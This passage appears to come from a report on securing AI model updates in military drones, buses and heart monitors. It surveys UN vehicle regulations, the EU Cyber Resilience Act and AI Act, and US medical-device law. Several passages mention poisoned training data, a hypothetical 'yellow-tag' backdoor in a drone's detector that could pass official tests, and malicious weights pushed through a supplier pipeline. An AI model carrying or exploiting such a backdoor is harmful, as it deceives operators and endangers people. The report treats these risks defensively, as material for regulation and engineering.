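The military drone is the hardest case, because jamming may also cut it off from the person who is supposed to confirm the target. It can still collect pictures, but it should not attack based on the output of a model that the enemy has had weeks to study. A commander may consider that too cautious, but someone who knows the age of the model should still make the decision before the mission, rather than let it be made by default because the software has no rule for it.

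Evidence of tampering calls for a stricter response than a missing timestamp. The drone should not load weights that fail their signature check. It should use the copy in its other slot or stay on the ground. It should also stop using a version when it receives a signed message that the version is dangerous. A heart monitor with damaged weights can switch off its AI and keep its simple alarms, if its designers made those alarms work without the model.

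Monitoring the model's performance helps with gradual decline, but according to the National Academies, AI models cannot reliably recognise input unlike anything in their training data. A detector that was not trained on a new type of cable may report a clear sky with full confidence. The mistake is more likely to be caught if the drone has a second sensor that works differently, such as a radar. If the radar repeatedly finds objects that the detector misses, the drone can restrict its own operation even while its timestamp is still valid.

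## What do laws and standards require?

The rules for an update depend on the equipment and the country. UN vehicle regulations cover a European bus, the Cyber Resilience Act usually covers an inspection drone sold in the European Union, and US medical-device law covers an American heart monitor. All three make the manufacturer responsible for updates, but they are less clear about when a supplier that changes only a model's weights needs a new assessment.

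### Vehicles

Two regulations from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, bind vehicle manufacturers in the countries that apply them. In the United States, which doesn't apply them, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and recall them if a defect turns up, as Waymo did.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers vehicle security in general. To get a new type of car, truck or bus approved, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling risks. These procedures must cover the type until the last vehicle of that type goes out of use. The manufacturer must monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe".

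The manufacturer must also assess a fixed list of threats, which includes employees who misuse their access to its servers, attacks that stop those servers working, forged updates, stolen signing keys and blocked update servers. Poisoned training data would come under the general duty to consider any other relevant risk.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers updates to cars, trucks, buses, trailers and farm vehicles. Before each release, the manufacturer must check that the update suits the vehicles it is meant for and assess whether it affects anything an authority has approved. The manufacturer must also record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that the update passed its tests. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

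Inspectors can identify a vehicle's approved software by an RXSWIN, a software identification number. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software covered by Regulation 79, on steering, has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register that links each RXSWIN to software versions and their hashes.

Under the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), changes to the regulation are binding from 4 June 2026. They revise the rules on these numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a page on a site that follows vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a later working paper, which interprets the revised rules as requiring a number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. The paper raises this as a question of interpretation, so it doesn't settle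 the matter.

The 2021 text requires manufacturers to protect an update's authenticity and integrity but does not mention freshness. They must "reasonably prevent invalid updates", but the text does not define "invalid". A manufacturer could therefore argue that an old version with a genuine signature is valid, although it would still have to treat a rollback as a security risk under Regulation 155.

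Authorities check compliance by auditing the manufacturer and testing a sample vehicle. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says on its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that its auditors also interview people involved. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so they have to impose security requirements on their suppliers, for instance by contract.

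Certificates under both regulations last up to three years. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must report on attacks and defences at least once a year. If it no longer meets the requirements, the authority must withdraw its certificate, and its vehicles can then lose their approval. Regulation 156 is milder because the authority can choose whether to withdraw a certificate, and vehicle approvals remain valid if the certificate expires.

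In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new types of car, truck and bus since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new types whose manufacturers send updates after registration that affect approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to other new types. In Great Britain, the first mandatory date for both is 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

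### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It excludes medical devices, vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules and certified aviation products. The drones' supplier would normally have to comply unless an aviation authority had certified its drones.

Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027. The supplier will have to distribute updates securely and provide security updates promptly and, in most cases, free of charge. Where technically feasible, it must keep security updates separate from updates that change what the product does. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them or turn automatic installation off. An operator could therefore still wait a short time after an update's release before installing it.

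The supplier must support the drones for at least five years, unless it expects them to be in use for less time. It must keep each security update available for ten years or until support ends, whichever is later. This helps a drone that comes out of storage late, but the supplier doesn't have to fix a flaw discovered after support ends.

The reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also apply to products already on the market. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report follows. The Act's introduction gives malicious code in the security update channel as an example of a severe incident. If an intruder published a malicious detector through the supplier's pipeline,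 the supplier would therefore have to report it even if no drone had crashed.

Most manufacturers assess their own products, but some categories that matter more for security need an outside assessment. National authorities can inspect products on the market, order recalls and fine manufacturers. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a manufacturer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

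Article 15 of the AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and tampering with the pre-trained components used in training. They must also deal with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release, so that biased outputs don't influence later training. The article does not prescribe signatures or any other method.

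The Act originally set August 2026 and August 2027 for these duties. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

As adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies to AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment, so it would cover many heart monitors with AI warnings. It does not apply directly to vehicles or drones, so the drones' supplier has no direct duty under it to guard against poisoning. Instead, the EU has to write similar requirements for vehicles and drones into its transport rules.

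### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to companies seeking to market a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It has covered new submissions since 29 March 2023. The company must submit a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones, and a plan for handling vulnerabilities. It must release routine fixes on a reasonable schedule, and must release fixes as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

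The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks this when it reviews the submission, and it can refuse a submission that lacks the required information. The section applies to a device already on the market only when its manufacturer makes a new submission, for example for a major change. An old heart monitor can therefore remain in a hospital without ever going through this review.

Section 515C of the same law lets the FDA approve some later changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends three parts for an AI device:

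1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on recordings from a new sensor.
2. A protocol for making them, including the choice of data, the retraining method, the tests the new model has to pass and how the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. The section is binding, but the guidance on how to write a plan is not. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain its adult heart model for children would probably need a new submission, because changes made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

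### US guidance on AI security

Most federal guidance on securing AI is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) sets out a general method for managing risk, and its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends ordinary software security advice to training data and weights.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partners, recommends using signatures or hashes to check where each model file came from and whether anyone has changed it. It also recommends fully evaluating the accuracy, performance and security of a new model version before deploying it. *AI Data Security* (2025), another joint publication, recommends signing trusted revisions of training data. Companies have no legal duty to follow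 either document unless a contract or another rule requires it.

The Defense Department can make its own rules binding on its staff. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, number 3000.09, requires further testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, so that safety features don't get worse. The defense budget law for 2026 directs the department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and to put them into its contracting rules. Suppliers have to meet them once they are in their contracts.

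### Is a change of weights a software update?

The rules above all cover a release that changes only the weights, but the test for whether it needs a new assessment differs from rule to rule.

| Rules | How they treat new weights | When a new assessment is needed |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | As a software update | If the authority decides that the change needs further tests or a new approval |
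| Cyber Resilience Act | As a change to the product | If the change affects required security or the intended purpose |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | As a change to the AI system | If the change was unplanned and affects compliance or the intended purpose |
| US medical-device law | As a change to the device | For many devices, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no authorised plan covers it |

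The vehicle rules are clearest on whether changing a model's weights counts as a software update. UNECE defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction". Weights are digital data, so changing them counts even if no code changes. The definition of an update also includes configuration parameters, which would cover a detection threshold.

The rules are less clear about whether new weights need approval. If a manufacturer retrains the pedestrian detector in a bus's automatic brakes, it must assess whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. Regulation 156 gives no numerical limit for this. A bus with a retrained detector could brake correctly in every official test and still behave differently on a foggy road, so two manufacturers could reasonably reach different conclusions. The manufacturer makes the first assessment,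 and it has to change the RXSWIN only if the update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector who checks only that number could therefore miss the new weights, but comparing hashes would reveal them.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as "computer code", so it is arguable whether model weights count. This makes little difference to whether the supplier needs a new assessment, because any later change to the product that meets the test in the table is a "substantial modification". Version 42 of the drones' detector, which only teaches it to see another cable, would probably not meet that test. A version trained on pictures from customers might, if it gave attackers a new way to poison the model and so weakened the product's security.

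Under the AI Act, a provider can avoid a new assessment by describing its retraining in advance. The Act expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after release, and its general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes. But it doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be. An assessor could examine much more in a plan that fixed the data sources and the minimum test scores than in a plan to "retrain every month on new data". Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

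US medical device law handles updates best in practice, because the manufacturer and the FDA can agree beforehand on a plan that sets out the permitted changes and the tests for them. The plan's protection still depends on those tests, which an update containing a backdoor could pass.

New vehicle rules may help later. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems in July 2026, with a six-month period before its adoption. A presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposes a separate management system for AI, which would require manufacturers to control data and model development, the stage at which poisoning happens.

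### Do approvals slow down security fixes?

A manufacturer may delay fixing a flaw if the fix could require a new approval, which gives attackers more time to use the flaw. Regulators have tried to avoid this by exempting many fixes. FDA guidance from 2017 says that a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, probably doesn't need a new submission. The introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act says that a security update is not a substantial modification if it reduces risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged. Regulation 156 also doesn't require approval for every update.

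These answers work well for ordinary code, where an engineer can often repair one faulty check and leave the rest of the program alone, but less well for weights. If the drones' supplier discovered the yellow-tag backdoor and retrained the detector to remove it, retraining could change the detector's answer on any picture, so the supplier could not honestly say the fix had no other effect. For medical devices, a plan approved in advance could include emergency retraining on checked data. Other suppliers could first switch off the affected function or restrict where the equipment operates, then test the replacement properly.

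Few enforcement cases are public, so it is hard to tell how strictly authorities apply these rules to updates. UNECE requires an authority that refuses or withdraws an approval to inform other countries, but not the public, so there may have been cases that were never published. The rules have affected what manufacturers sell. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car did not meet Regulation 155.

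In the United States, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies devices with security flaws and lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. The Justice Department brought the case under a law against defrauding the government, not under section 524B, and the settlement did not establish that the claims were true.
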